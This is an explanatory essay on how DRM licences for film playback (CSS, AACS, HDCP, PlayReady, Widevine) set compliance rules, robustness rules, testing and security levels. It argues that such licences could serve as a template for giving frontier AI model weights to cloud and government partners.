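# DRM compliance and robustness rules as a template for licensing frontier model weights to partners

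## What was the bargain between film studios and makers of players?

Digital rights management (DRM) combines encryption and licensing so that a film plays only on approved devices and under set conditions. Before a company can sell a player, television or app that opens protected films, it must sign a contract with the licensor, the body that owns the protection technology. The contract contains compliance rules, which govern what the product may do with a film, and robustness rules, which set how hard the product's protections must be to defeat. In exchange, the company, called the licensee or in some contracts the "adopter", receives the cryptographic keys its product needs to open protected films.

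Contracts of this kind have governed home video since the DVD. They may also suit another kind of valuable file, the weights of frontier AI models, which are sometimes stored on machines belonging to cloud companies, governments and other outside organisations. Whether they do depends a good deal on why the film contracts were written the way they were.

### The schemes and their licensors

The consumer electronics industry introduced the DVD in 1996. According to *Copyright and DRM* (Anderson, 2020), Hollywood said it would not release first-class films on the new disc without a decent copy-protection mechanism, and arguments over the mechanism delayed the launch. The machine makers gave way because the film and music industries, though about a tenth of the size of the computer industry, controlled the material their machines were meant to play.

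The argument led to the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypts the video on a DVD. CSS is licensed by the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), a not-for-profit corporation that the film, computer and electronics industries run together. In a sworn statement, *Reply Decl. of John J. Hoy*, the association's president dates the invention of CSS to July 1996 and recalls "innumerable meetings" among companies from the three industries (Hoy, 2000). According to the court findings in vLex's *Realnetworks, Inc. v. Dvd Copy Control Ass'n*, film companies hold five of the twelve seats on the association's board, one short of half, while electronics makers and computer makers hold three each and one director is at large.

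Blu-ray discs use the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). Its licensor, AACS LA, is also a joint body. The *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022) lists eight founders: Disney, Warner Bros., Sony, Panasonic, Toshiba, IBM, Intel and Microsoft.

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) covers the cable between a player and a screen. Intel developed it and licenses it through a subsidiary, Digital Content Protection LLC.

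Two DRM schemes that matter for streaming each belong to a single technology company. Microsoft owns and licenses PlayReady, and Google owns and licenses Widevine. Google's *Overview* lists Netflix, Disney+ and Amazon Prime Video as Widevine users.

### One film, from studio to screen

Suppose a streaming service sends a film to a set-top box that uses PlayReady. The service encrypts the film with a content key, a number that both encrypts and decrypts the file. According to Microsoft's *License Acquisition*, the service computes this key from a secret seed and a key identifier. It writes the identifier and the address of a key server into the file's header, then sends the file. The encrypted file needs no further protection, because a viewer who copies it from a friend still has to obtain permission to play it.

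When the viewer presses play, the DRM software in the box looks for a permission it has already stored. If it finds none, it sends the key server a request containing the header and some information about the device. The server holds the same secret seed, so it can combine the seed with the identifier and arrive at the same content key. It then encrypts that key with the box's public key. Only the matching private key, which stays inside the box, can undo this step. The server adds conditions, such as an expiry date or a limit on the number of plays, signs the whole package and returns it. (Microsoft calls this package a "license" as well. It is a small data file, quite separate from the contract that the maker of the box signed.)

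A device certificate, a signed credential that identifies a device or model line, gives the server a reason to trust the device. Microsoft runs the authority at the top of the PlayReady system and, according to its *PlayReady Certificates and Certificate Authority*, can revoke certificates as well as issue them.

The box now checks the signature, recovers the content key and decrypts the film piece by piece. On better hardware this happens inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from the device's other software, so someone who has taken over the operating system should still be unable to read the keys. The picture then travels over a cable to the television, and the conditions in the package may require HDCP on that cable. If the screen does not support it, playback may fail, according to Microsoft's *PlayReady DRM*.

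With Widevine, the viewer's device reaches Google's key service only through a proxy that the streaming company operates. The proxy checks each request and attaches the company's own business rules before passing it on.

A disc player may never go online, so the disc has to carry its keys in encrypted form. Under AACS, the licensor gives the player's maker a set of device keys for a particular device or group of devices. Each disc holds an encrypted block of keys. The player uses its device keys to decrypt part of the block and calculate another key, which it uses in further steps to decrypt the film. The licensor authorizes playback in advance by issuing the device keys, so no server has to approve it when the disc is played.

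### Why the contract binds the maker

Encryption usually protects two parties who trust each other from an eavesdropper. A studio that sells a film to the public can't rely on that trust. To play the film, the viewer's device must hold the key and, for a moment, an unlocked copy. The device is in the viewer's home, where its owner has years to take it apart. From the seller's viewpoint, Anderson writes, the owner of a PC is the "enemy". A PC can copy any file perfectly, so a single unlocked original can become millions of copies. The computer industry told the music companies that DRM on a general-purpose computer was intrinsically impossible.

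The studio's security therefore depends on how another company built the device. Satellite broadcasters were a little better off, since they issued smartcards to their own subscribers and could replace them for several dollars each after someone broke the cards' security. A studio selling discs had no equipment of its own in the customer's home.

The studios also could not count on the makers' goodwill, because the market, left to itself, rewarded makers for building the protection badly. DVDs carried region codes, which were supposed to stop a disc bought in one part of the world from playing in another, and customers preferred players that let them switch this off. According to Anderson, every vendor therefore wanted to sell "the second most insecure player on the market", which would be weak enough to please buyers while a rival's even weaker player drew Hollywood's anger.

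Software companies also tried to bind viewers. Hoy stated that, to his knowledge, every company licensed to make CSS software required its customers to click through an agreement forbidding reverse engineering. But viewers are numerous and unknown to the studios, and few are worth suing. Makers are easier to hold to an agreement because they are few and identifiable and have something to lose. Widevine's *Overview of Technology* gives totals of 5 billion devices and 1,000 partners. Some of those partners are streaming services that make no devices, so each device maker's agreement must cover millions of devices on average.

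### Keys for a signature

Makers of players accept a licence in exchange for the keys or certificates their devices need. Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024) states that licensed products need device keys to operate. A company signs the agreement and pays an annual fee. The licensor then countersigns and sends instructions for ordering keys, which it need not deliver until the company has paid for them in full. Similarly, Microsoft's *Distribution to end users with PlayReady* names two agreements that a device maker must sign before it may receive documentation, a kit for generating certificates and production device certificates. Microsoft's *License to use PlayReady* requires a manufacturer to have its licence before it begins developing the product. The obligations fall on whoever decrypts films, so a content owner who only encrypts them needs no licence.

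The rules also help determine which products are licensed. The HDCP agreement defines a "Licensed Product" as one that follows the technical specification and meets all the applicable compliance and robustness rules. A company that ships a box breaking those rules therefore breaks its promise, and the box falls outside the permission the company paid for. For most new players, AACS also requires certification, a finding that the product meets the rules.

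Terms do not vary with a licensee's bargaining power, at least on paper. Every company that wants CSS agrees to a uniform set of rules, according to *RealNetworks Inc. et al. v. DVD Copy Control Association* (2009), the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of a case about DVD copying. The HDCP licensor may change its rules after a licensee signs, giving licensees twelve months to adapt, provided that the change does not materially raise the cost or complexity of the technology. Devices already shipped are exempt.

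Few products come from a single company, so the licences also have to cover the supply chain. In a common PlayReady arrangement, a chip vendor prepares the software, a brand owner obtains certificates from Microsoft, and a contract manufacturer receives both and builds the device. Under the HDCP agreement, a licensee may sell most unfinished components only to other licensees or approved resellers. A licensee that hires an outside manufacturer is also responsible for that manufacturer's conduct as if it had done the work itself.

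Studios and makers sign separate contracts. The US Federal Communications Commission's *Digital Output Protection Technology and Recording Method Certifications* (2004), a review of thirteen protection technologies for digital television, describes this arrangement for Digital Transmission Content Protection, which guards films on home networks. Makers sign an adopter agreement, and film companies sign a content participant agreement. The second gives film companies advance notice of certain rule changes and a right to object. It also lets them seek a court injunction against a maker that breaks the rules, even though they have no contract with that maker. Lawyers call a company in this position a third-party beneficiary. AACS grants the same right, but the only film companies that hold it are its founders and those with at least $5 million of AACS-protected sales in the previous year.

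This seems to me<br>

 the term that gave the rules most of their force, since the companies that would lose money from a weak player could act against its maker themselves.

### The law behind the contract

A contract binds only those who sign it, so someone who reverse engineers the keys and builds a player with them has not broken any promise to the licensor. The studios lobbied for statutes to close this gap. The United States passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998, and Europe followed with its own directives. These laws protect the mechanisms that enforce copyright, so that bypassing them, or selling a tool that does, can itself be unlawful.

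The statute can apply to licensees too. RealNetworks, a software company, used its CSS licence to make RealDVD, a program that copied DVDs. In *Realnetworks, Inc. et al v. DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. et al* (Justia, 2009), the court granted a preliminary injunction, finding that the copying both breached the licence and circumvented a protection measure.

The statute matters most when keys leak. After the HDCP master key leaked in 2010, hardware makers could in principle generate working device keys without signing a license. The licensor could no longer withhold keys, which had been its main leverage over makers. According to CDRinfo, an Intel spokesman said that putting the technology into a chip would be difficult and costly, and that legal remedies remained.

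### The proposal for model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model without further help from the developer. A model partner is an organisation, other than the developer, whose machines store or run the weights.

The developer's problem resembles the studio's. It can encrypt the weights in transit and in storage, but the partner's machine has to decrypt them to use them. Anderson traces one of the available defences, the trusted execution environments in Arm and Intel processors, to an effort in the early 2000s by Microsoft, Intel and others to build DRM into the PC. That effort failed, but the hardware remained. Such hardware can support remote attestation, in which a machine provides signed evidence of the software it is running. A developer could require this evidence before releasing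 a decryption key, much as a key server requires a device certificate.

The proposal would treat a partner that receives frontier weights the way the studios treated a maker of players. The partner would sign a contract before it received any keys. The contract would limit what the partner may do with the weights, set how hard its protections must be to defeat, and provide for checks. Partners with stronger verified security could hold more capable models.

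A television maker signs the licence and then sells the set to a stranger, who may attack it, whereas a cloud company or ministry licensing model weights would keep the machine. The contract would therefore bind the party with the best opportunity to copy the weights, while film licences did not bind viewers. But the developer would also rely on that party to build and run the protections and to report honestly when they failed.

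## What must a licensed device do, and who checks it?

Under Digital Content Protection's licence, a television that receives a film over an HDCP connection "shall not make any copies of Decrypted HDCP Content for any purpose", apart from temporary buffers. It may hold a frame in memory to freeze the picture or to show one programme in the corner of another, but only for as long as the task requires. It may send the sound to other equipment, but it may pass on the picture only if it is also a repeater, a device that encrypts the film again before sending it to another screen.

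These are compliance rules. To stop people getting round them, a robustness rule in the same licence forbids the maker to build in any switch, button, service menu or cuttable circuit trace that would defeat the protections or expose the decrypted film to copying. Suppose a set never records anything in ordinary use, but a repair technician can send the unencrypted picture to a spare socket by pressing four buttons on the remote control. The maker broke its licence by shipping that set, even if nobody ever uses the buttons.

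Microsoft divides the PlayReady rules along the same line. In its *Compliance & Robustness Rules*, the robustness rules set a level of protection for each type of asset, meaning anything the product has to keep secret or unaltered, such as a key, a clock setting or the film itself. Some compliance rules apply to companies that make no devices. For example, according to *PlayReady Compliance and Robustness Rules (CR&RRs)*, a company that runs a key server must frequently update its revocation lists, which identify the certificates it should no longer trust.

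A tester can check many compliance rules by plugging in the device and watching its output. Robustness rules are much harder to check because they concern what would happen if a skilled person attacked the device, so the tester has to study the design or attempt the attack.

### Grading the attacker's tools

Each robustness rule specifies an asset, a class of tools that an attacker might use against it, and the standard that the protection must meet against those tools. The rules don't require protection to be unbreakable, because no maker can guarantee that.

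Digital Content Protection gives examples of each class. "Widely Available Tools" are things that average users can buy at a reasonable price, such as screwdrivers, clips and soldering irons. "Specialized Tools" are also easy to buy but more technical. They include devices that read and rewrite memory chips, and debuggers and decompilers, which help a programmer work out what software does. The protection must be strong enough that it "cannot be defeated or circumvented" with tools from either class. An attacker with professional equipment may succeed, but "only with difficulty". This equipment includes logic analysers, which record the signals passing between chips, and systems for taking chips apart.

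The licence's test excludes professional tools that a supplier provides only under a non-disclosure agreement. It also excludes "Circumvention Devices", products sold specifically to defeat HDCP. A maker therefore does not breach this rule just because a box that strips the encryption from a cable works on its player, even if the box is cheap and easy to buy. An addendum for version 2 of HDCP qualifies the exclusion by stating that the existence of such a box excuses no maker from any rule, and that if many consumers start using one, the licensor will consider whether makers have to respond.

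Tools also improve, so a product that met the standard when it was designed may fail a few years later, when anyone can download software to do what once required a laboratory. Once an HDCP licensee learns of such a change, it has eighteen months to stop distributing the weak version and switch to one that meets the rules under the new conditions. The clause does not require it to recall or repair sets it has already sold. Eighteen months is a long time to keep selling a product with a known weakness, though a maker may need much of it to redesign a chip. The text of the rules can also stay the same for years. Microsoft's *Robustness Rules for PlayReady Products* (2024), posted in July of that year, is dated October 2017.

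Microsoft's checklist for makers of high-security PlayReady products applies the same method with finer divisions. It has classes for widely available and specialised tools, and splits professional tools into software and hardware. The standard then varies with the asset:

| Attack | Widely available tools | Specialised tools | Professional software tools | Professional hardware tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
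| Discovering confidential information | Cannot succeed | Only with difficulty | Only with difficulty | Only with difficulty |
| Altering the device's last known good date and time | Cannot succeed | Cannot succeed | Only with difficulty | Only with difficulty |
| Discovering device secrets | Cannot succeed | Cannot succeed | Cannot succeed | Only with difficulty |
| Intercepting decrypted video in transmission | Cannot succeed | Cannot succeed | Cannot succeed | Only with difficulty |

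The date and time are on the list because a device needs them to enforce expiry dates. A customer who could turn the clock back might keep watching a rental after it expired. Someone who extracted the device secrets, such as the private key that unlocks content keys, could do far more damage, because those secrets unlock every film that a server sends to the device. That is probably why the clock has weaker protection.

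### Two assets on the SL3000 checklist

Security Level 3000, or SL3000, is a PlayReady grade that Microsoft introduced in April 2015 for products whose protections run inside a trusted execution environment. A device's level partly determines which films it may receive, so makers have a strong reason to reach SL3000. Microsoft's checklist has 51 requirements and applies to what Microsoft calls an "Intermediate Product", such as a chip with its protected software, which another company will build into a television or set-top box.

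The main requirement for decrypted video is that it never leave the trusted execution environment in readable form. Code running elsewhere on the device must have no access to it. To check this, the reviewer studies the product's architecture, reads its code and runs penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. Video in transmission must be secure against anyone with software tools or ordinary electronic equipment, and should be difficult to intercept even with professional hardware. The checklist calls for a review of architecture and code for this second requirement, but no penetration test.

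The checklist sets different standards for software and hardware attacks on device secrets. An attacker must be unable to discover the secrets with widely available tools, specialised tools, professional software tools or "any software running outside the PlayReady Trusted Execution Environment". The last category has no limit on the attacker's skill or budget, so a product fails even if only an intelligence agency could get the secrets by breaking into the operating system. An attacker with professional hardware tools may be able to discover the secrets, but "only with difficulty".

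Other entries cover indirect routes to the same secrets. Code inside the trusted execution environment handles these secrets, so the maker must prevent anyone from altering that code with software tools or by exploiting the moment when the device powers up or down. The maker must also prevent anyone from returning the update process to an older, weaker version. Each device needs its own symmetric key (one that both encrypts and decrypts), accessible only to code inside the trusted execution environment. Giving devices separate keys should limit what an attacker gains by breaking into one of them.

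The checklist leaves the reviewer a lot of freedom. It gives testing procedures for only the first ten requirements, and the entry for the other 41 is "Etc." It lists penetration tests three times, each "under tools XYZ", a placeholder for whatever tools the reviewer chooses. A chip maker could record a pass whether it spent a week or a year on those tests.

For attacks with professional hardware, eight of the entries define sufficient difficulty as a benchmark that a "typical consumer", even one with instructions, should be unable to carry out the attack without risking serious damage to the product or personal injury. The benchmark applies to intercepting video in transmission and to altering device secrets. The entry on discovering device secrets does not include it or otherwise define "difficulty".

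This standard is undemanding. A typical consumer has never used a logic analyser, so on a literal reading a product could comply even if any competent electronics laboratory could break it. The benchmark makes more sense for preventing millions of households from copying films at home than for stopping one expert from extracting a perfect copy and posting it online. Makers of cheap consumer goods would probably not have signed anything much stricter, and licensors had some means of revoking stolen keys.

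The benchmark would be close to useless for model weights because the likely attackers of a partner's servers are criminals, intelligence agencies and the partner's own engineers, some of whom use professional tools every day. A licence for weights could name an asset, a class of attacker and a standard, as DRM rules do, but it would need a different scale of attackers.

### Makers who assess themselves

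Two companies share the work of checking an SL3000 device. The company that makes the chip-level product must review the security of its hardware and firmware before distributing it, and give a written report of the review to the companies that will build on it. It can do the review itself or hire a test laboratory. Microsoft requires the review at this stage because the protections lie deep in the hardware, where a television maker may be unable to examine them.

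The maker of the finished device then checks the rest. It must use a chip-level product that meets the SL3000 requirements and follow the rules for its own part of the design. It may then ship the device with an SL3000 certificate. It does not have to show the device to a laboratory, and Microsoft does not require it to share its test results with anyone. A key server may therefore accept a device based on two companies' assessments of their own work.

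HDCP licensees also have to test their products before releasing them. Digital Content Protection supplies a list of nineteen questions and strongly recommends that a named test engineer complete it for every model. Several questions require a written explanation, for example of how the product keeps its device keys confidential. A few require a small experiment. In one, the engineer searches the product's software for device keys with grep, a standard text-search program. In another, the engineer changes a random byte of the program and confirms that it stops working, since HDCP software must detect tampering. Tests like these are easy to run and would catch a maker that had carelessly left its keys exposed, but they give little idea of how long the product would resist a skilled attacker.

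Makers can also send HDCP products to authorised test centres, which connect them to approved analysers and test how they handle protected video over HDMI, DisplayPort and similar interfaces. Digital Content Protection's *A Note about Licensing and Compliance* recommends this testing but states that a pass does not establish that the product meets the compliance or robustness rules, and does not certify it. If a flaw turns up later, the maker cannot use the test result to prove that it complied with the licence.

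Self-assessment leaves testing to the maker, which already has the source code and circuit diagrams, so it need not reveal trade secrets to an outside tester. A licensor can also take on another hundred makers without hiring more testers. But makers can have a reason to weaken the controls. DVD buyers, for example, preferred players with weaker region-code controls. Under self-assessment, a maker that would sell more units with a certain weakness also decides whether that weakness is a breach. Phrases such as "only with difficulty" make it easier to decide that it isn't, because even honest engineers can disagree about what they mean.

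### Buying a player and taking it apart

A licensor that relies on self-assessment can still inspect products once they are on sale. Under the HDCP licence, Digital Content Protection may buy a product on the open market and examine it. It may also request a sample, and the maker must cooperate within reason. The maker must also provide the service manual once for each model, under a non-disclosure agreement, and may choose to provide more information.

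If the licensor buys a device through ordinary channels instead of requesting a sample, the maker has no chance to prepare a specially secure unit for the inspector. But the inspection clause does not permit the licensor to decompile or disassemble the maker's software. This seriously limits the inspection, because the robustness rules require software makers to disguise how their code handles keys and to make the code check itself for tampering, and an inspector can hardly judge how well they did this without taking the code apart.

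An eligible film company that believes in good faith that a device model breaks the robustness rules can ask the maker to submit detailed technical information to an independent expert. The film company pays, and the maker must agree to the choice of expert but may not refuse unreasonably. Film companies can use this procedure only once for each device model, unless the maker revises the product to fix an alleged fault.

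The licence also lets the maker refuse to take part, and forbids anyone to draw an adverse inference from a refusal. Even if the maker agrees, the expert's report carries no more weight in a dispute than any other relevant evidence. The procedure could help a maker clear its name, or help companies settle a dispute without going to court, but it is of little use against a maker that knows its product is weak.

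Digital Content Protection also monitors the market. It reports getting websites to remove more than 4,000 listings for unauthorised devices and devices that illegally circumvent HDCP, and suing sellers who persisted. The figure is evidence that the licensor looks for offenders, but it does not measure how often ordinary licensees break the robustness rules, because a hidden weakness in a well-known brand's television would not show up in an online listing.

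### Outside laboratories

According to Google's Widevine, authorised "third party labs" may help a company build Widevine into its product, run the test plans and send the results to Widevine for final review. Microsoft does not require test results from a company other than the maker for a finished SL3000 device.

Such a system can handle a large number of products. Irdeto, one of these laboratories, advertises a total of more than 1,000 certified device models in *widevine 3pl services*, though this figure doesn't measure how closely it examined each one. The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest, because a laboratory that helped design a product may later test it and have to report its own mistakes. Widevine's final review should catch some of these mistakes, but a reviewer working from test results will struggle to notice a flaw the tests didn't cover.

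Widevine has a separate certification for people and companies that install its systems for clients. Widevine says they must sign several agreements, attend three days of training and score at least 90% in an exam. The certification covers the installer's knowledge, not the security of any device.

The AACS agreement for Blu-ray contains a much more detailed testing scheme. Once AACS LA announces that an authorised test body is available, new players must obtain an "Acknowledgement of Compliance Testing" before they go on sale, and makers have thirty days to begin testing the players they are already shipping. The agreement sets no calendar date for these steps. Players already on the market can stay there unless they fail the tests.

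To obtain an acknowledgement, a maker submits one unit of its player and a completed yes-or-no questionnaire. The test body examines the unit at its own premises or the maker's. The tests must be objective and reproducible, with a clear pass or fail, and the licensor must describe them in enough detail for makers to run them without help. A maker whose player fails can fix it and try again. It can also take the decision to arbitration within thirty days, where it must prove that the player should have passed. The arbitrator tries to finish within a month, and the loser pays the costs.

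Testing one unit covers every player that meets the test criteria in materially the same way. AACS LA treats two players with different cases and model numbers as a single implementation if they are identical inside. A single model can also count as several implementations if the maker buys chips from different vendors and those chips protect films by different methods. This is a sensible way to define what a test covers, since a buyer could not tell such players apart.

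Makers have good reason to want the acknowledgement because it comes with a "Limited Safe Harbor", which prevents AACS LA and film companies from obtaining damages or an injunction over the aspects of the product that the tests covered. Suppose the tests cover how a player controls its outputs but not how it stores its keys. The maker is protected if the output controls later prove faulty, but can still be sued if someone extracts the keys because the maker stored them badly.

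If an outside test body passes a player in error, the maker keeps the safe harbour for every unit distributed before it received notice of the error. The safe harbour also covers units distributed during a reasonable period for retesting, as long as the maker takes reasonable steps to correct the fault. AACS LA can withdraw an acknowledgement if the maker made material misrepresentations in the questionnaire.

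Makers can earn the right to do more of the testing themselves. Once a maker's product has passed a particular test by an outside body, the maker may run that test on its later products and submit the results for confirmation. The safe harbour does not cover aspects tested this way. If any of the results are wrong, the maker loses the privilege until it passes an outside test again. A maker can also apply to become an authorised test body, which may certify its own players, with the safe harbour, if it sends the results to AACS LA. It must accept periodic audits, and AACS LA can end its status if an audit finds material inaccuracies.

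### What a test result is worth

The AACS and HDCP licences differ in who bears the risk of a flaw that testing missed. An HDCP licensee bears it however many tests its product has passed. The AACS safe harbour moves part of the risk to the film companies, which lose the right to sue over the tested aspects. This makes manufacturers more likely to pay for outside testing, but the film companies benefit only if the tests prevent more harm than lawsuits would have deterred.

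The AACS tests are probably better at checking how a player behaves than how well it resists attack. A laboratory can establish that a player switches off an output when it should. It's much harder to write a reproducible pass-or-fail test for whether a professional could defeat a protection "only with difficulty", because the answer depends on who tries and for how long. The tests will also lag behind new attacks. AACS LA can add a test in response to a hack, but only after notice and a thirty-day comment period, and the change normally takes effect ninety days after a further notice. Makers can have up to eighteen months if the change would force them to alter their designs materially.

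Laboratory work is also expensive, and a laboratory examines only one version of a product. A software update a month later may introduce a vulnerability that nobody outside the company has looked for. Microsoft reduces the expense by concentrating the review on the chip-level product, so one review can serve every television built around the same chip. But any flaw the reviewer misses will also be in all of those televisions.

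The case for outside examination is stronger for model weights. A developer would have far fewer partners than a film licensor has device makers, and a single stolen copy could do much more harm than a leaked film, so the developer could justify spending heavily on each examination. But a data centre changes constantly as its operator installs software, replaces machines and hires people, so a certificate issued in March may be badly out of date by June. The developer also can't buy a partner's data centre to inspect it, as it could a consumer device, so it would have to secure any access it needed through the contract.

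### Keys on the maker's own premises

The robustness rules mostly concern products in consumers' homes. But the company that orders a key holds it before it goes into a product, and this stage looks more like a partner's custody of model weights.

Digital Content Protection sets rules for this period. A licensee must keep device keys in a secure location on its premises that only authorised employees may enter. These employees must sign in and out, and lock the keys in a safe when nobody is using them. A licensee that stores keys electronically must encrypt them, protect the drive with a password and record each time an employee accesses the keys. It must give the licensor the names of these employees before they see any keys, and keep their number to the "strictest minimum". One designated person receives all the highly confidential material that the licensor sends. The licensee must immediately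 report in writing any unauthorised use or disclosure it discovers.

The addendum for HDCP 2 extends the record-keeping to components that already contain keys. A maker that supplies these components to other licensees must record who received each one, in enough detail to trace it, and keep the records for three years. The licensor can demand to see the records, and failing to maintain them is itself a material breach.

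The general audit clause is much narrower than these duties. It lets the licensor audit a licensee's records and processes to confirm that the licensee sold components only to permitted buyers and paid the correct fees. It does not provide for an auditor to visit the secure room, inspect the safe or compare the access log with the list of authorised employees. A licensee could neglect all these precautions for years without the licensor finding out, unless a key leaked. The clauses describe careful custody well, but a developer that copied them into a licence for model weights would need to add a right to inspect the licensee's precautions on site.

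## How do security levels decide which content a device receives?

A phone with weak protection can usually still play a protected film, but at a lower resolution. Streaming services encode a film at several resolutions and release the higher ones only to devices with a high enough security level, a published grade of protection.

### Where a device unlocks the film

A device decrypts the film with the content key, then decodes the compressed video into frames for the screen. An attacker could try to steal the key or the compressed film during decryption, or the frames during decoding. The levels in Widevine and PlayReady depend mainly on whether these steps happen inside a trusted execution environment.

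*A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems for Secure Mobile Content Delivery* (Rafi, Shepherd and Markantonakis, 2023) describes three Widevine levels, L1 to L3, with L1 the most secure. PlayReady has two levels for commercial use, SL2000 and SL3000. Axinom's *Content Key Usage Policies*, a guide for streaming services that use Axinom's key servers, defines SL2000 security as software-based and SL3000 security as hardware-based.

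| Level | Where decryption happens | Where video processing happens |
|---|---|---|
| Widevine L1 | Trusted execution environment | Trusted execution environment |
| Widevine L2 | Trusted execution environment | Ordinary memory |
| Widevine L3 | Ordinary software | Ordinary software |
| PlayReady SL3000 | Trusted execution environment | Trusted execution environment |
| PlayReady SL2000 | Ordinary software | Ordinary software |

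L2 devices are rare. *Widevine L1 vs L2 vs L3*, a guide by Fora Soft, a company that builds video products, attributes this to cost. The trusted execution environment is the expensive part, and a manufacturer that has already paid for one can also protect the decoded picture for comparatively little.

A program that records the screen captures a black rectangle on an L1 device, but on an L3 device the keys and frames pass through memory that the operating system can read. The Widevine software mixes the keys into its decryption tables to hide them, but Fora Soft reports that researchers have publicly broken this technique more than once since 2019.

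### One playback request

Before playback, the service encrypts each version of the film with a different key. If all the versions shared one key, a phone licensed for the standard version could also decrypt the ultra-high-definition file. The audio may need its own key too. In Microsoft's *Media Services PlayReady license templates*, video that requires SL3000 must use a different key from the audio, which should require only SL2000 or lower.

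When the viewer presses play, the app reads a list of the available versions. The list does not specify the security level each version requires. According to DASH-IF (2024), an industry group that writes streaming guidelines, this is a matter of policy that the player can't work out on its own. The device's DRM software then sends its request to the key server. In PlayReady, the device's certificate includes its security level.

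The server reads the device's security level and compares it with the minimum the service has set for each key. Axinom's server leaves out any key that requires a higher level than the device has, and refuses the request if no keys remain.

The server sends each remaining key in a playback licence, along with the conditions for using it. Microsoft's *License and Policies* lists dozens of possible conditions, including a minimum security level of 150 (for testing), 2000 or 3000. The device must check this minimum too, and may decrypt the film only if its own level is at least as high.

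Other conditions cover outputs, such as a requirement to use HDCP on an HDMI cable. If a tablet can't use HDCP, Microsoft allows it either to block the HDMI output and show the film on its own screen or to refuse to play the film. Microsoft warns that refusing to play it would frustrate viewers.

The server relies on the certificate and does not examine the device. It therefore depends on earlier testing, such as the SL3000 review, and on the certificate staying inside the device, which has not always happened.

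### Three devices request the same film

Suppose a service offers a film in standard definition (SD), high definition (HD) and ultra-high definition (UHD, or 4K). Three customers request it, one on an L3 phone, one on an L1 phone and one on an SL3000 television.

For the phones, the service follows Netflix's published rule for Android, which requires L1 for HD and limits L3 devices to SD. For the television and for UHD on phones, it uses the default settings in *Content Usage Rules for OTT for MDRM eCommerce*, Nagra's manual for a system it supplies to streaming services. Those settings require SL2000 for SD and HD, and SL3000 or Widevine's hardware level for UHD.

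| Device | SD key | HD key | UHD key |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3 phone | Yes | No | No |
| L1 phone | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the service offers UHD on phones |
| SL3000 television | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The L3 phone can download the encrypted HD and UHD files, but it can't decrypt them. Its player falls back to the SD version, and the customer may never learn why the picture is less sharp.

The L1 phone meets the minimum level for all three versions of the film. Suppose its owner connects it by cable to an old monitor that supports only version 1 of HDCP. Nagra's Widevine defaults require no HDCP for SD, version 1 for HD and version 2.3 for UHD, so the monitor could show the film in HD but not in UHD. The television needs no cable because it shows the film on its own panel.

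A service may apply further tests. Netflix, for example, publishes a list of the Android models and chips that can play its films in HD, so an L1 certificate alone may not be enough to get HD.

### Who sets the thresholds

Google and Microsoft define the levels, but a streaming service decides which level each version requires. The studios that supply its films limit that choice by attaching security requirements to their contracts. Law Insider, a contract database, quotes a clause from five video-on-demand agreements under which the service must "strictly comply" with a schedule of content protection requirements.

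A clause in three subscription agreements, quoted in Law Insider's *Common use of Geofiltering Clause in Contracts*, covers general-purpose computers that fail to meet a protection requirement. The service must stop offering current films in HD on every such platform except those it "justifiably knows are in compliance". The service must also tell the studio promptly if it learns of a breach, but it need not report other people's hacks of HDCP.

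The studios also have a common reference, the Specification for Enhanced Content Protection, which MovieLabs first published in September 2013. MovieLabs is a non-profit research organisation that the six major Hollywood studios set up in 2006 (The Broadcast Bridge, *MovieLabs Updates Enhanced Content Protection Specification*). MovieLabs (2024) says the specification is meant to protect 4K films, films with high dynamic range (a wider range of brightness) and "early window" films, which reach homes soon after their cinema release.

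The specification covers the whole route from the key server to the screen. MovieLabs' *Distribution Technology* lists the specification's topics, including protected hardware for keys, a secure path for decoded video, revocation, certification, and watermarking, which marks a copy so investigators can trace it.

MovieLabs issues no keys and signs no licences with device makers, so the specification binds a company only if a contract requires it. It is also fairly general; Copyright and Technology's *MovieLabs Releases Best Practices for Video Content Protection* (2013) called it "not really a specification" because an engineer could not build a product from it. The same article explained that a looser document is appealing because a licensing body such as AACS LA can take several years to write detailed rules, by which time the technology may be out of date. AACS itself was designed for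 discs when hardly anyone streamed video.

DRM companies responded to the studios' demands. Microsoft says software-based PlayReady devices are approved for 720p and 1080p video (pictures with 720 and 1,080 lines). After working with the media industry, it introduced SL3000 in 2015 for higher resolutions and early window films. It markets SL3000 as "PlayReady Enhanced Content Protection", almost the same name as the MovieLabs specification, which came out less than two years before SL3000.

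*HbbTV DRM Specification Explained* (2025), a presentation by the HbbTV Association, a standards group for internet-connected televisions, reports that content owners increasingly require stricter DRM as picture quality rises. It also reports that 70% of HbbTV televisions since 2017 support SL3000, rising to 85% for those since 2022. The association did not weight these percentages by market relevance, so they don't show how many homes have such a set. They do suggest that television makers will pay for better security when their customers would otherwise miss the best picture quality.

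MovieLabs has kept revising the document. Version 1.3, from December 2020, added advice on disabling debugging interfaces, as more viewers watched premium films on phones and tablets that no television company controlled. Version 1.4, from August 2024, added security practices for companies that run streaming services.

### The same level, different limits

Services interpret security levels differently. Nagra's defaults allow HD on devices with only software protection. JW Player, another video platform, allows such devices 720p by default but requires L1 or SL3000 for 1080p, according to its *Studio DRM Policy Reference (JW Platform)*. Customers of either company can change the defaults.

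A single service can also set different limits for devices at the same security level. According to Fora Soft, Chrome and Edge on a Mac run Widevine at L3, the same level as a cheap phone. On a Mac, Netflix allows 1080p in Chrome and 720p in Edge, but it limits L3 phones to SD.

| Service or supplier | Device with software protection | Highest resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix | Android phone at L3 | SD |
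| Netflix | Edge on a Mac | 720p |
| Netflix | Chrome on a Mac | 1080p |
| Disney+ | Computer browser | 720p |
| JW Player (default) | Any L3 or SL2000 device | 720p |
| Nagra (default) | Any L3 or SL2000 device | HD |

Security alone is unlikely to explain these differences, since an attacker can inspect a laptop's memory at least as easily as a phone's. Commercial pressure may explain some of them. Phone makers can build L1 phones, and a strict rule for Android gives them a reason to do it. A Mac owner can't get L1 in Chrome, so a streaming service that limits that customer to SD might just lose a subscriber. A developer that assigned security levels to its model partners would face a similar temptation to relax the rules for a large customer that couldn't meet them.

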